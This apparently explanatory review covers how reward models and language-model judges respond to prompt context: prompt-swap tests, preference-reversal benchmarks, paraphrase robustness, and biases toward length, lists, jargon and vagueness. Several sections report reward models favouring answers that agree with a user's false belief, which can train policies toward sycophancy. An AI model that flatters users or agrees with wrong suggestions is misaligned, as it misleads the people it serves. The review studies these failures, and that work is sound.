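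The two findings are compatible because one concerns the scores themselves and the other concerns the gap between them. Suppose the two vaccine accounts score 2.0 and 1.2 under their own prompt, and −1.0 and −1.8 under a request for a pasta recipe. Both scores fall by 3, so the reward model responds to the mismatch, but the gap stays at 0.8. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out that tests based on reward gaps cancel any shift the two answers share. Neither study ran both tests on the same model, so how often this pattern occurs is unknown.

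Scores drop because the answer doesn't match the prompt, not because each prompt adds its own arbitrary constant to the score. When the researchers replaced the real answer with a stock reply, it scored higher under the original prompt than under random ones only about as often as expected by chance. A change of topic doesn't fully explain the drop either, since scores also fell by 1.1 to 2.6 standard deviations under prompts on a related task that asked for something else. Rewording the original prompt had little effect.

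Detecting an off-topic answer is much easier than deciding which of two relevant answers better suits a request. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, trained a small decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the answer alone, and used the reconstruction error to measure how well the two matched. The measure rated an original answer a better match than a stylistic rewrite of it in up to 87.7% of cases, but it did no better than chance at distinguishing the chosen answer from the rejected answer to the same prompt. The decoder captures only one kind of match, and a finer measure might do better. Still, a reward model could learn this kind of relevance, pass every test that replaces the prompt with a random one, and rank all relevant answers by length.

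### Language-model judges without the task

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested two language-model judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, replacing every prompt with the same generic instruction. They measured what share of the variation in scores lay between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt. On HelpSteer2, the share barely changed for Sonnet, from 0.46 to 0.45, and rose for Haiku, from 0.50 to 0.54. Since the judges no longer saw the original prompts, the clustering of scores by prompt must have come from the answers themselves.

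That clustering was a poor substitute for the prompt. On the related HelpSteer dataset, the researchers compared each scoring model's average score for a prompt's answers with the average human rating. The correlation ranged from 0.40 to 0.58 with the real prompts and from −0.03 to 0.15 with the generic prompt. These per-prompt averages don't measure how often the scoring models would have changed their ranking of two answers.

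Removing context does more harm when a judge cannot infer it from the answer. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, withheld context from judges asked to find errors. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that the passages it retrieved did not allow an estimate. The judge found no error in three runs without the passages, but when given them, it pointed to one that stated a price range per square foot.

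The same difference appeared across LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark for checking claims against sources. Three judges reached a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it, where guessing gives 0.5. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but every judge with the source did much better than any judge without it. Another experiment varied four inputs separately and found that the source accounted for all of the improvement in finding errors, while adding the user's question did not help. The wording of the request can therefore matter less than other parts of the context, and a test that removes only the prompt would miss their effects.

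Kumar and colleagues also had a model revise its answers using the judge's feedback, on tasks with explicit constraints that a program could check. When the judge could not see the task, the share of constraints satisfied fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the model to revise without any feedback raised it to 87%. Feedback from a judge that saw the user's request but not the constraints lowered the share nearly as much as feedback from one that saw neither. Unlike a mathematics solution, an answer that breaks a word limit usually contains no trace of the limit.

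### What a stable gap can mean

A score gap that stays stable when the prompt is swapped is appropriate for a preference that should hold almost everywhere, such as a preference for accuracy, but a preference for length would produce the same result. The swap test measures how much a preference depends on the prompt. Whether it should depend on the prompt is a separate judgment about the feature that decided the choice. Mao and colleagues treat a large gap without the prompt as a sign of prejudice, which is reasonable for a preference for length but would also count against one for accuracy.

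Scores under random prompts are harder to judge because both answers are usually irrelevant. Neither vaccine account helps someone who wants a pasta recipe, so annotators would have little basis for ranking them, and a gap of 0.8 in favor of the longer one is hard to call right or wrong. The gap may also have little practical effect, since a policy writes its answers for the prompt it receives and the reward model will seldom have to compare two replies to a different question.

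A change in the score gap doesn't prove that the model follows a sensible rule either. Training rarely includes missing or mismatched prompts, so the change may be a reaction to unfamiliar input. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski warn of this for their own generic instruction. Mao and colleagues did not apply their split to the implicit reward in DPO, because its values can be very unstable when the prompt and answer don't belong together. They also excluded judges that compare two answers in one input, since the order of the answers can affect the verdict. Rewording the prompt is a useful control. If the gap changes as much under a paraphrase as under a new request, the change is weak evidence that the model uses context.

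The most informative replacement prompt keeps both answers relevant but reverses which one is preferred, as adding "briefly" to the vaccine question does. Annotators can then say which ranking is correct, as they do in preference-reversal benchmarks.

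## Do reward models change their verdict when the context changes, and only when it should?

In 2024 Pitis and colleagues released a dataset of preference reversals called Reasonable Preference Reversal. In one example, the prompt asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer covers vitamin C, fiber and the history of Hawaiian pizza, while the other covers sales and supply chains. The first is better if the essay should use nutritional facts and historical data, and the second if the essay should consider the economic impact on the food industry.

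Every pair of answers comes with two contexts that have opposite labels, so a reward model that sees only the prompt and the answers should be right about half the time. Each context is either a criterion, which is a short sentence about what the answer should contain, or a scenario, which describes who is asking and why, such as a high school student working on a project for a nutrition class. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the data, so the researchers checked it by having people judge 100 samples of each form.

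| Judge | No context | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model, 7B | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| UltraRM, 13B | 52.3% | 87.6% | 77.3% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70B | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Mistral reward model after fine-tuning on reversals | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| People | – | 97.0% | 95.0% |

These accuracies overstate how responsive the models are to context. Suppose a model correctly reverses its ranking for a share s of the pairs and keeps the same ranking for the rest. It scores 100% on the pairs it reverses and 50% on the others, so its overall accuracy is (1 + s)/2. The Mistral model's accuracies of 86.7% and 74.9% then correspond to correct reversals in 73% and 50% of pairs.

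Fine-tuning on roughly 34,000 samples from the reversal data and UltraFeedback raised both figures to about the human level. The test pairs came from the same generator as the training pairs, which probably helped. On Multifaceted Bench, a separate dataset that supplies context in system prompts, the same fine-tuning raised accuracy from 67.9% to 78.7%. Without added context, accuracy rose from 81.8% to 83.8% on RewardBench and fell only slightly, from 77.6% to 77.2%, on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots.

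A benchmark can include context without testing whether a model uses it. Preference Bench, for example, supplies a grading criterion with every pair, but the Mistral model scored almost as well without the criteria (89.4%) as with them (91.5%), because the better answer was usually better under any reasonable criterion.

### Instructions to reward bad answers

Pitis and colleagues also added instructions that should override a model's usual ranking. For the "nonsense" criterion, they asked for a response that made no sense and a random rating. For the "negative" criterion, they asked for examples of poor answers and told the model to rate poor responses higher. The table shows how often each model still agreed with the original preference labels. They treated 50% agreement as ideal under the nonsense criterion and lower agreement as better under the negative criterion.

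| Judge | Chatbot Arena: usual / nonsense / negative | Preference Bench: usual / nonsense / negative |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model, 7B | 77.6% / 66.7% / 64.8% | 89.4% / 80.8% / 50.5% |
| UltraRM, 13B | 77.1% / 71.8% / 71.9% | 88.8% / 59.7% / 46.7% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 8B | 72.7% / 54.3% / 69.8% | 88.3% / 73.8% / 86.5% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70B | 77.8% / 45.2% / 35.2% | 91.6% / 28.9% / 30.8% |
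| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0% / 49.8% / 39.3% | 85.4% / 49.3% / 30.9% |
| Mistral after fine-tuning on reversals | 77.2% / 53.5% / 51.8% | 91.3% / 54.2% / 29.3% |

The Mistral reward model's agreement on Chatbot Arena under the negative criterion was 64.8%, compared with the 22.4% it would have had if it had reversed all its rankings. It mostly kept preferring the answers it was supposed to mark down. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model hardly changed its rankings on Preference Bench. GPT-4 Turbo and the larger Llama model came much closer to reversing theirs. Fine-tuning on ordinary reversals helped the Mistral model too, although it only brought agreement on Chatbot Arena down to about chance.

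The nonsense criterion is harder to interpret because it calls for both a random rating and a nonsensical response. Random ratings would give 50%, but if the response should be nonsensical, the worse answer arguably deserves the higher score. The larger Llama model's 28.9% on Preference Bench fits the second reading. Both criteria are also unusual, since a reward model's training data seldom contains prompts for which the worse answer wins. These results therefore show more about the strength of a model's default ranking than about how it handles everyday contexts.

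### Four answers and a prompt for each

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a benchmark of more ordinary requests, with 1,097 items drawn from chat, writing, reasoning and safety tasks. For each item, language models wrote four answers to the same task in clearly different styles, varying in formality, conciseness, technical level, objectivity and structure. A language model then read all four answers and wrote a prompt for each, describing a situation in which that answer would be the best choice. It was instructed not to name the style.

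In one item, two users ask what armed robbery means. The first is preparing legal documents and needs a precise, objective definition, which favors a short, formal answer. The second is planning a safety workshop for teenagers and wants an explanation that will hold their attention, which favors a long, chatty one. A reward model with a fixed preference for either style would get one of these prompts wrong. So would a model with a fixed preference for shorter or longer answers, since the answers written to be terse averaged 528 tokens and those written to be verbose averaged 1,117.

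Zhou and Li evaluated 24 reward models and language-model judges. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a conventional reward model that outputs a single score, had the highest accuracy on pairs, at 69.97%. Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model that ranked all four answers at once, had the highest accuracy at picking the best of four, at 49.27%, just ahead of the Skywork model at 49.16%. A model that ignored the prompt would pick the same answer under all four prompts, so it would be right 25% of the time.

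The benchmark compares each pair of answers under both of their tailored prompts, so the earlier formula applies. An accuracy of 69.97% means the model correctly reversed its ranking in 40% of pairs, if it never reversed one in the wrong direction. The Skywork model did best on safety and chat items, at about 73%, and worst on reasoning, at 65.85%. Zhou and Li suggest that derivations and code explanations leave less room for differences in style.

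Some of the errors may come from the labels. Language models wrote the answers and the prompts, and other language models checked that each prompt favored its intended answer. The researchers inspected a random fifth of the items by hand. People might disagree with some of the remaining labels, particularly where one answer was only slightly better suited to the request.

### Stated criteria and implied needs

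Pitis and colleagues tested the same pairs of answers with criteria, which state what a user wants, and with scenarios, which only imply it, so their data allows a fairly clean comparison of the two. The Mistral reward model scored 12 points lower with scenarios than with criteria, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 15 points lower, but people scored only 2 points lower.

A scenario requires an additional inference. Pitis and colleagues calculate the reward gap as an average over the user intents that the prompt leaves open:

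gap(x, A, B) = sum over intents i of P(i | x) × gap(i, A, B)

Suppose the 240-word account of vaccines is worth 0.8 more than the 80-word account to someone who wants a full explanation, and 0.8 less to someone who wants a summary. A request for "under 100 words" makes it almost certain that the person wants a summary. If the probability of that is 0.95, the expected value of the long account minus that of the short one is 0.05 × 0.8 − 0.95 × 0.8 = −0.72, so the short account is much better.

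Suppose a nurse asks for text to print on an appointment card. Most people would infer that the text should be short. If they put the probability of that at 0.8, the gap is −0.48 and the short account ranks first. A reward model that assigns a probability of 0.4 gets a gap of +0.16 and ranks the long account first, even though it scores both accounts correctly when given the intent. The paper's error bound separates errors in inferring the context from errors in judging the answers given that context.

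Criteria can also be easy to follow because they share vocabulary or subject matter with the right answer. In the pineapple example, the criterion mentions nutrition and the better essay mentions vitamin C, so a reward model could choose correctly by matching topics. Topic matching helps less in RMGAP, where the four answers cover roughly the same content in different styles. This may be why the best model on RMGAP scored lower than the older Mistral model did on scenarios, though the two datasets differ in many other ways.

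To change the verdict, an implied need must also outweigh the reward model's default preference. If the longer account has a default advantage of 0.8 on every prompt, a hint that lowers its relative score by 0.6 still leaves it 0.2 ahead.

A reward model can still learn to account for implied needs. After fine-tuning, the Mistral model was only 2.3 points less accurate on scenarios than on criteria, about the same gap as for people. Its earlier weakness therefore seems to have come at least partly from training data with few cases of implied needs.

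### The same request in different words

A reward model should keep its ranking when only the wording of a request changes. Zhou and Li wrote two paraphrases of every tailored prompt and counted how often a model ranked all four answers in the same order under all three wordings.

| Judge | Correct on pairs | Correct best of four | Same order under three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any fixed ranking that ignores the prompt | 50% | 25% | 100% |
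| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking four answers at once | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking four answers at once | 67.83% | 46.75% | 10.08% |
| Qwen3-235B, scoring answers one at a time | 58.08% | 34.61% | 40.01% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, scoring answers one at a time | 52.51% | 29.15% | 42.26% |

The Skywork model and Qwen3-235B were almost equally accurate, but the Skywork model was far more consistent. However, the comparison exaggerates how much wording affects the language-model judges. When a judge ranked four answers at once, Zhou and Li shuffled the answers before each request to counter position bias, so some of the changes in ranking may come from the new order rather than the paraphrase.

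The measure is also strict for every model, because swapping the two worst answers counts as a change even though the benchmark doesn't specify which of them is better. So the Skywork model's 57.95% does not mean that its top choice changed for the other 42% of prompts. Some paraphrases may also have changed the request slightly, since they had to pass only an automatic similarity check.

A reward model can also be highly consistent because the prompt has little effect on its scores. Two models that used the implicit reward from direct preference optimization kept the same order for 56% and 59% of prompts, about as often as the Skywork model. But they ranked only about 55% of pairs correctly, close to what a fixed ranking would achieve.

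*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 changes to RewardBench that should have left the correct rankings intact. Accuracy dropped for all kinds of reward models tested, from a 3-billion-parameter scalar model to a 70-billion-parameter judge. Of the seven scalar models, the most accurate on the original benchmark lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

Many of these changes affected the answers as well as the prompt, so they don't isolate the effect of context. When the researchers paraphrased the prompt and both answers together, the accuracy of the reward model they had trained fell by 4.9 to 11.8 points, depending on the type of task. Two other changes encoded only the prompt, in a simple letter-shifting cipher with instructions for reading it.

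In another test, Wu and colleagues copied the better answer into the prompt, told the model to ignore it, and then gave the original request. They expected the ranking to stay the same, but one could argue that it should change, because a user who has already seen an answer may not want it repeated word for word. Even in a test designed around irrelevant context, whether the context is irrelevant can be a matter of judgment.

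The same researchers then trained a reward model with a penalty for giving different scores to an answer and its paraphrase. On ordinary chat items, the applicable changes lowered this model's accuracy by an average of 7.9 points, down from 15.3. Accuracy on the unmodified items fell from 93.6% to 90.5%.

### The best and the worst thing ever

A small change in wording can also reverse a question's meaning. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token as a one-word reply to questions about "the greatest thing ever", "the best thing ever" and "the worst thing ever".

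Replacing "greatest" with "best" made little difference, as it should, and the two sets of scores were highly correlated in every model. Asking for the worst thing raised the scores of negative words, so the models responded to the reversal. In five of the ten models, scores also became more sensitive to differences among negative words than among positive ones.

But the reversal was incomplete. Some words scored highly under both questions, including "depends", "impossible" and "sonder", a recently coined word for the realization that every stranger has a life as vivid as one's own. "Depends" is a defensible, if evasive, reply to either question, but "sonder" is harder to justify as a good answer to both.

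Other tokens scored badly under both questions. This makes sense for fragments of computer code, which answer neither question. But when Christian and colleagues searched for the lowest-scoring replies of two or three tokens, they also found a word for a religious group in the results for both questions. They suggest that terms for minority groups appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected training answers, which teaches the reward model to penalize the terms themselves. If they are right, this is spurious transfer, because annotators rejected hostile uses of a word and the model learned to penalize the word in any context.

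The experiment covers very short replies to unusual questions. The effects might be weaker for longer answers, which give a reward model more to judge.

### When the user suggests an answer

A user's opinion can affect how an assistant should reply, for instance by showing which misconception to address, but it does not change which answer is correct. If someone asks when Jenner first vaccinated a person against smallpox and adds, "I think it was 1789," the correct year is still 1796. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong.

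Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on questions about general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. For each model, they kept only the questions where it scored the correct option highest. They then added a user's suggested answer to the prompt, either right or wrong, and scored the options again. A model unaffected by the suggestion would therefore choose the user's answer 0% of the time when it was wrong and 100% of the time when it was right.

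| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

The AllenAI model shows the clearest pattern of deference. It almost always agreed with correct suggestions, but it also agreed with more than half of the wrong ones, on questions it had just answered correctly. The older DeBERTa model agreed with correct and wrong suggestions at similar rates. It agreed with only 60.2% of the correct ones, so adding a sentence to the prompt must have disrupted its rankings in some other way too. The three Skywork models, which were trained the same way from different base models, agreed with between 23.7% and 43.1% of wrong suggestions.

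The order of the options in a prompt should not matter either. When Fein and colleagues moved the correct option among positions A to D, all five models favored some positions over others.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested longer answers. For each question, they wrote a prompt in which the user held a false belief, then generated 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. They called the reward tilted toward agreement if the endorsing answers had the higher average score, which happened for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The rate was similar across several public reward models. It was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer by asking "Are you sure?" than when the user tentatively suggested one.

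The two studies measure different things. A reward model that doesn't know the correct answer can give the false one a higher average score regardless of what the user believes. Fein and colleagues largely rule this out by selecting questions that each model could answer. Shapira and colleagues measure the preference across many full-length answers of the kind an assistant would write.

### How annotators' choices produce a reward for agreement

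Shapira and colleagues also derive the condition under which preference data leads to a reward for agreement. Consider all pairs in which one answer endorses the user's false belief and the other corrects it. If P is the probability that annotators prefer the endorsing answer in a given pair, the relevant quantity is the average log-odds:

B = average over pairs of log( P / (1 − P) )

When the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model learns them exactly, endorsing answers receive the higher average reward if and only if B is positive. This is because the log-odds of a choice equal the reward gap.

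B can be negative even when a majority favors agreement. Suppose annotators choose the endorsing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 1% of the time in the tenth, perhaps because the error there is obvious. The log-odds are 0.41 in each of the nine pairs and −4.60 in the tenth, so B is about −0.09, and the average reward slightly favors correction.

Annotators could favor agreement because an agreeable answer feels more supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues point out that in either case the resulting bias depends on the prompt. It can favor either side of a dispute, depending on which side the user takes.

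Sycophancy is therefore a rule that depends on context, since a reward model cannot reward agreement without information about what the user believes. Separating the reward into a prompt-free and a prompt-related part would not show that sycophancy is a prejudice. If users were equally likely to suggest 1789 and 1796, the effects of their suggestions could cancel out completely in the prompt-free part.

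Fein and colleagues also found sycophancy hard to remove. They reduced length bias by removing a direction in the model's internal activations that distinguished verbose answers from concise ones. The same method could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects, such as less agreement with right ones.

### Both failures in one model

The same reward model can respond too little to relevant context and too much to irrelevant context. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B was the most accurate model on pairs in RMGAP, yet it misjudged 30% of comparisons in which the prompt indicated the better answer. It also adopted a user's wrong suggestion 23.7% of the time on questions it could answer. Its Llama-based counterpart misjudged 32% of the RMGAP comparisons and adopted 30.8% of wrong suggestions.

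The two faults can coexist because a reward model responds to each part of the context separately. It may have learned to respond strongly to "I think it was 1789" and weakly to "I need this for an appointment card". Changing the model's general sensitivity to prompts could strengthen or weaken both responses together. A model with no sensitivity at all would keep the same ranking under every wrong suggestion and every paraphrase, but it would also keep that ranking when the context should reverse it.

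Reversal data teaches a reward model that context can change a ranking, but not, by itself, which parts of the context should have no effect. For that, the training data would also need pairs in which the prompt changes, for example by adding a user's mistaken belief, while the preferred answer stays the same.

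## How far do preferences for length and format spread?

Length and formatting are easy to count, so researchers have measured reward models' preferences for them more often than for almost any other feature. Most of the results are averages over many prompts, which alone don't show whether a model prefers the feature only where it suits the prompt. Suppose a reward model prefers the bulleted version of an answer for 90% of test prompts. If bullets suit exactly those prompts, the model's preference depends on context in the right way. If bullets suit only 60% of the prompts, the model is also choosing them where people would rather have prose. To show spurious transfer, a study needs prompts for which people don't want the feature, and a reliable judgment of which answer to each prompt is better.

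### Length in early reward models

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets, then trained a policy on each reward model. The datasets were WebGPT, which contains human judgments of long answers to general questions; Stack, which ranks technical answers by upvotes; and RLCD, which consists of synthetic dialogues.

| Dataset | Preferred answer is the longer one | Correlation of score with length | Share of reward gain not explained by length |
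|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 27% |

The preference data favored longer answers only slightly. For WebGPT, the best length-only rule would give the longer answer an advantage of ln(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23. Yet the WebGPT reward model's scores had the strongest correlation with length, measured among eight answers to the same prompt. To find the cause, Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward gap for each training pair over several passes through the data. Most gaps stayed close to zero, so the model learned little from most pairs. Where the gaps were large, the model usually favored the longer answer, including in most of the pairs it confidently got wrong. Length seems to have dominated the model's scores because the model learned little else from the data.

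For the last column of the table, the researchers sorted answers into groups 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after policy training within each group. On WebGPT, the average score rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length. Almost all the gain came from answers getting longer, from an average of 100 tokens to 230. This estimate is shaky because very few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. When the researchers kept the policy closer to its starting point, 15% of the gain was not explained by length.

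They also replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. Language models standing in for annotators preferred the resulting policies to the starting models 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on the three datasets, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for policies trained on the learned rewards. But length alone doesn't explain these wins. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced longer text than training on the length-only reward (141 tokens against 118), but the longest answers won only 48% of comparisons.

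All of this is evidence of a strong average preference for length. The study doesn't separate out prompts that call for a short answer, so we can't tell from it how the reward models behaved on those prompts.

### Length in newer reward models

The five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested in 2026 depended much less on length. Among 64 answers to the same general instruction, the absolute correlation between score and length averaged 0.10. The 2023 study used different prompts and answers, so the two sets of correlations are only roughly comparable.

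In another test, the same researchers generated three solutions to grade-school mathematics problems: an incorrect one, a correct one of about the same length and a wordier version of the correct one. The ordinary solutions averaged 171 to 184 words and the wordy ones 477. A reward model that scores solutions on correctness should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct one is wordy. The oldest model, based on DeBERTa, did little better than chance on the ordinary solutions but usually preferred the correct one when it was wordy. Several newer models were instead more likely to choose the incorrect solution when the correct one was wordy.

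Fein and colleagues point out that developers had curated the newer models' training data to remove a preference for long answers, and suggest that the curation overcorrected. The result comes closer to showing spurious transfer than an average does, because correctness determines which solution should win. A preference for concise answers that is reasonable when both solutions are correct carried over to comparisons where it favored a wrong one. In an experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), penalizing length during policy training shortened the answers but also made the policy overconfident and less accurate.

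### Extra information and padding

A longer answer may contain more information or just more words. Hu, Song and colleagues make this distinction for language-model judges in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They divide an answer's win rate into desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness and doesn't depend on length, and information mass, which depends on length. In their experiments, length affected the verdicts by changing how much information an answer contained.

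To test whether reward models also score padded answers higher, researchers have to lengthen an answer without improving it. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, a study of five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions and rewrote each answer to amplify the feature. It then rewrote the amplified version to remove the feature, and the two rewrites formed a counterfactual pair. Because both versions were rewrites, incidental changes were less likely to favor one of them.

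Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork, a public preference dataset, ranked the same pairs. Across the five features, the models' rankings differed from the human majority's choice on 39.4% of pairs.

The instruction for length was to make the answer longer but change nothing else. The reward models scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. In the datasets that Singhal and colleagues used, the longer answer won 56% to 63% of comparisons. The questions and annotators differed, but the contrast suggests that annotators often choose long answers for what the extra text contains. The rewrites also added some content. One, for example, adds that exercise should last at least 30 minutes a day.

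A preference for padding is a different error from spurious transfer. If a reward model scores an 80-word account of vaccines higher after it has been padded to 240 words, it is treating length as information, and this would be the same error under any prompt that asks for an explanation. The edited pairs measure this error, but they don't measure spurious transfer, because the study doesn't divide its questions by how long an answer they call for.

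### Letting the preferred length depend on the prompt

A prompt with a word limit directly tests for spurious transfer. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary reward models from six versions of Qwen and Llama on a public dataset of assistant conversations. They then tested the models on pairs in which both answers suited the request but only one obeyed a stated length limit. Accuracy was close to 50% for every model. Scores rose with length, so the models were evidently sensitive to it, but they didn't use it to judge whether an answer obeyed the limit.

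This is fairly strong evidence that a length preference persists where the user has ruled it out, but the models were weak, with 56% to 64% accuracy on ordinary pairs, and their training data may have contained few length limits. A word limit is also the most explicit form of context, so the test doesn't cover cases where a reader would have to infer that a short answer is better.

Cai and colleagues first tried adding ordinary preferences with length limits in the prompts. The models quickly learned to follow the limits but became worse at judging quality. The researchers then developed response-conditioned Bradley–Terry training, which keeps the answer fixed and compares two prompts. If annotators chose a 240-word account of vaccines, the new training pair states that this account is a better reply to "How do vaccines work?" than to the same question with a limit of 100 words. For a rejected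 80-word account, the order is reversed, because that account obeys the limit. The added loss is

loss = −log σ( r(x, y) − r(x₁, y) ) − λ log σ( r(x₂, y′) − r(x, y′) )

where y is the chosen answer, y′ is the rejected one, x₁ is the prompt with a limit that y breaks, x₂ is the prompt with a limit that y′ meets, and λ sets the weight of the second term.

Since each comparison uses one answer, the prompt-free reward h(y) cancels, and a rule that favors longer answers can't reduce this loss. But f(x), the part of the score that depends only on the prompt, no longer cancels. With only the first half of the added data, a reward model could satisfy every comparison by scoring answers low whenever the prompt contains a limit. The model apparently did this when the researchers left out the second half, since answers scored lower under a limit even when they obeyed it. With either half alone, accuracy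 on the length-limit test fell to between 33% and 46%. With both halves, a limit has to lower the score in one and raise it in the other, so the model has to compare the limit with the answer.

The researchers also tested how well the models judged quality, using pairs rewritten so that the better answer was longer in half of them. Ordinary reward models scored 54% to 61%. Models trained with ODIN, a method that learns a separate length score and discards it, scored 56% to 68%. The response-conditioned models, which learn when length matters, scored 70% to 73%.

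Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, build the dependence on the prompt into the reward model itself:

r(x, y) = quality(x, y) + w(x) × length(x, y)

Here quality and length are two learned scores. Training pushes the quality score to be uncorrelated with the number of tokens and the length score to be correlated with it. The weight w(x) depends only on the prompt. If the length score gives the longer account of vaccines an advantage of 0.8, a weight of 1 preserves that advantage and a weight of 0 removes it. In principle, a single reward model could favor detail in explanations and ignore length in answers to questions about dates.

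The researchers trained such a model on WebGPT and compared it with an ordinary one, ODIN, and one trained on length-balanced data. The table's last column is an estimate that assumes annotators chose the longer answer in 55.7% of pairs, the figure from Singhal and colleagues for the same dataset.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors when annotators chose the shorter answer | Errors when they chose the longer answer | Estimated share of longer answers chosen |
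|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 64.2% | 19.5% | 73% |
| Length-balanced data | 59.1% | 37.2% | 44.3% | 48% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 39.1% | 45.1% | 48% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 46.6% | 30.5% | 59% |

The adaptive model chose longer answers about as often as annotators did. Bu and colleagues labeled pairs length-neutral or length-sensitive by which answer won, not by what the prompt asked for. A short answer might have won because the long one contained a mistake. The error rates would also be similar if the model had learned a moderate preference for length and applied it to every prompt.

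A second analysis does divide the results by type of prompt. The researchers took questions from four Reddit forums, on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. They measured each reward model's accuracy after lengthening the chosen answer and shortening the rejected one, then after doing the reverse. The difference between the two accuracies shows how strongly length affects which answer the model scores higher. The ordinary model depended heavily on length in every forum, and ODIN depended on it much less. The adaptive model's dependence varied by forum, and matched the correlation between length and human ratings more closely than the other models' did. This is direct, though limited, evidence that a reward model can learn how much length matters for different kinds of questions. All four forums give advice, so none of them is a clear case where people want a one-line answer.

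The gain in accuracy was also uneven. The adaptive model was more accurate than the ordinary one on WebGPT and on a set of assistant dialogues, but less accurate on technical questions and when built on either of two other language models.

### Lists, jargon and vagueness

Of the features Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, structure was the one reward models preferred most strongly and the one on which they differed least from people's choices. The models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, but differed from the human majority on only about 15% of pairs, because people chose it about as often. The questions were single sentences from Chatbot Arena, such as "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" A list is a natural way to answer many of them. On this evidence, the preference is not a bias, at least for short questions.

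The training data contained a milder version of the same preference. In the 2,500 Skywork pairs the researchers examined, annotators had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured. The rise from 65.5% to 89.5% on the edited pairs does not necessarily mean that the reward models exaggerated what they had learned, because people's preference was also much stronger on those pairs. The researchers suggest that a feature is more noticeable when little else differs between two answers.

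Jargon gave almost the opposite result. The reward models preferred the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, so on average they did not favor it, while people preferred it 20.9% of the time. If the two sets of choices had been unrelated, they would have disagreed on about 49% of pairs (0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209). They actually disagreed on more than 50%, so the reward models' choices gave no indication of when people would accept technical language. The average doesn't show this. Some of the disagreement is noise, since the annotators often split two to one.

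The questions about vagueness concerned research on language processing, where Bharadwaj and colleagues expected a lack of detail to be a clear flaw. They judged the answers themselves because the questions required expertise. The reward models still preferred the vaguer version about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human judgments on more than half of the pairs. In one pair, they preferred an answer that listed headings such as "Diverse Applications" and "Ongoing Challenges", with little under any of them, to one that explained specific methods. People had clearly rejected vagueness in the context tested, but vague answers are rarely welcome anywhere, so the preference was probably wrong from the start rather than a good one applied too widely.

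Across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and winning the comparison averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. Three language-model judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also often disagreed with people, especially about length and vagueness.

When labeling the study's training data, the researchers had GPT-4o record whether each question asked for a list and whether it was technical, but they don't report results separately for these groups. Doing so would show whether the reward models preferred lists even when the question gave no reason for one.

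### Counterexamples that apply to every prompt

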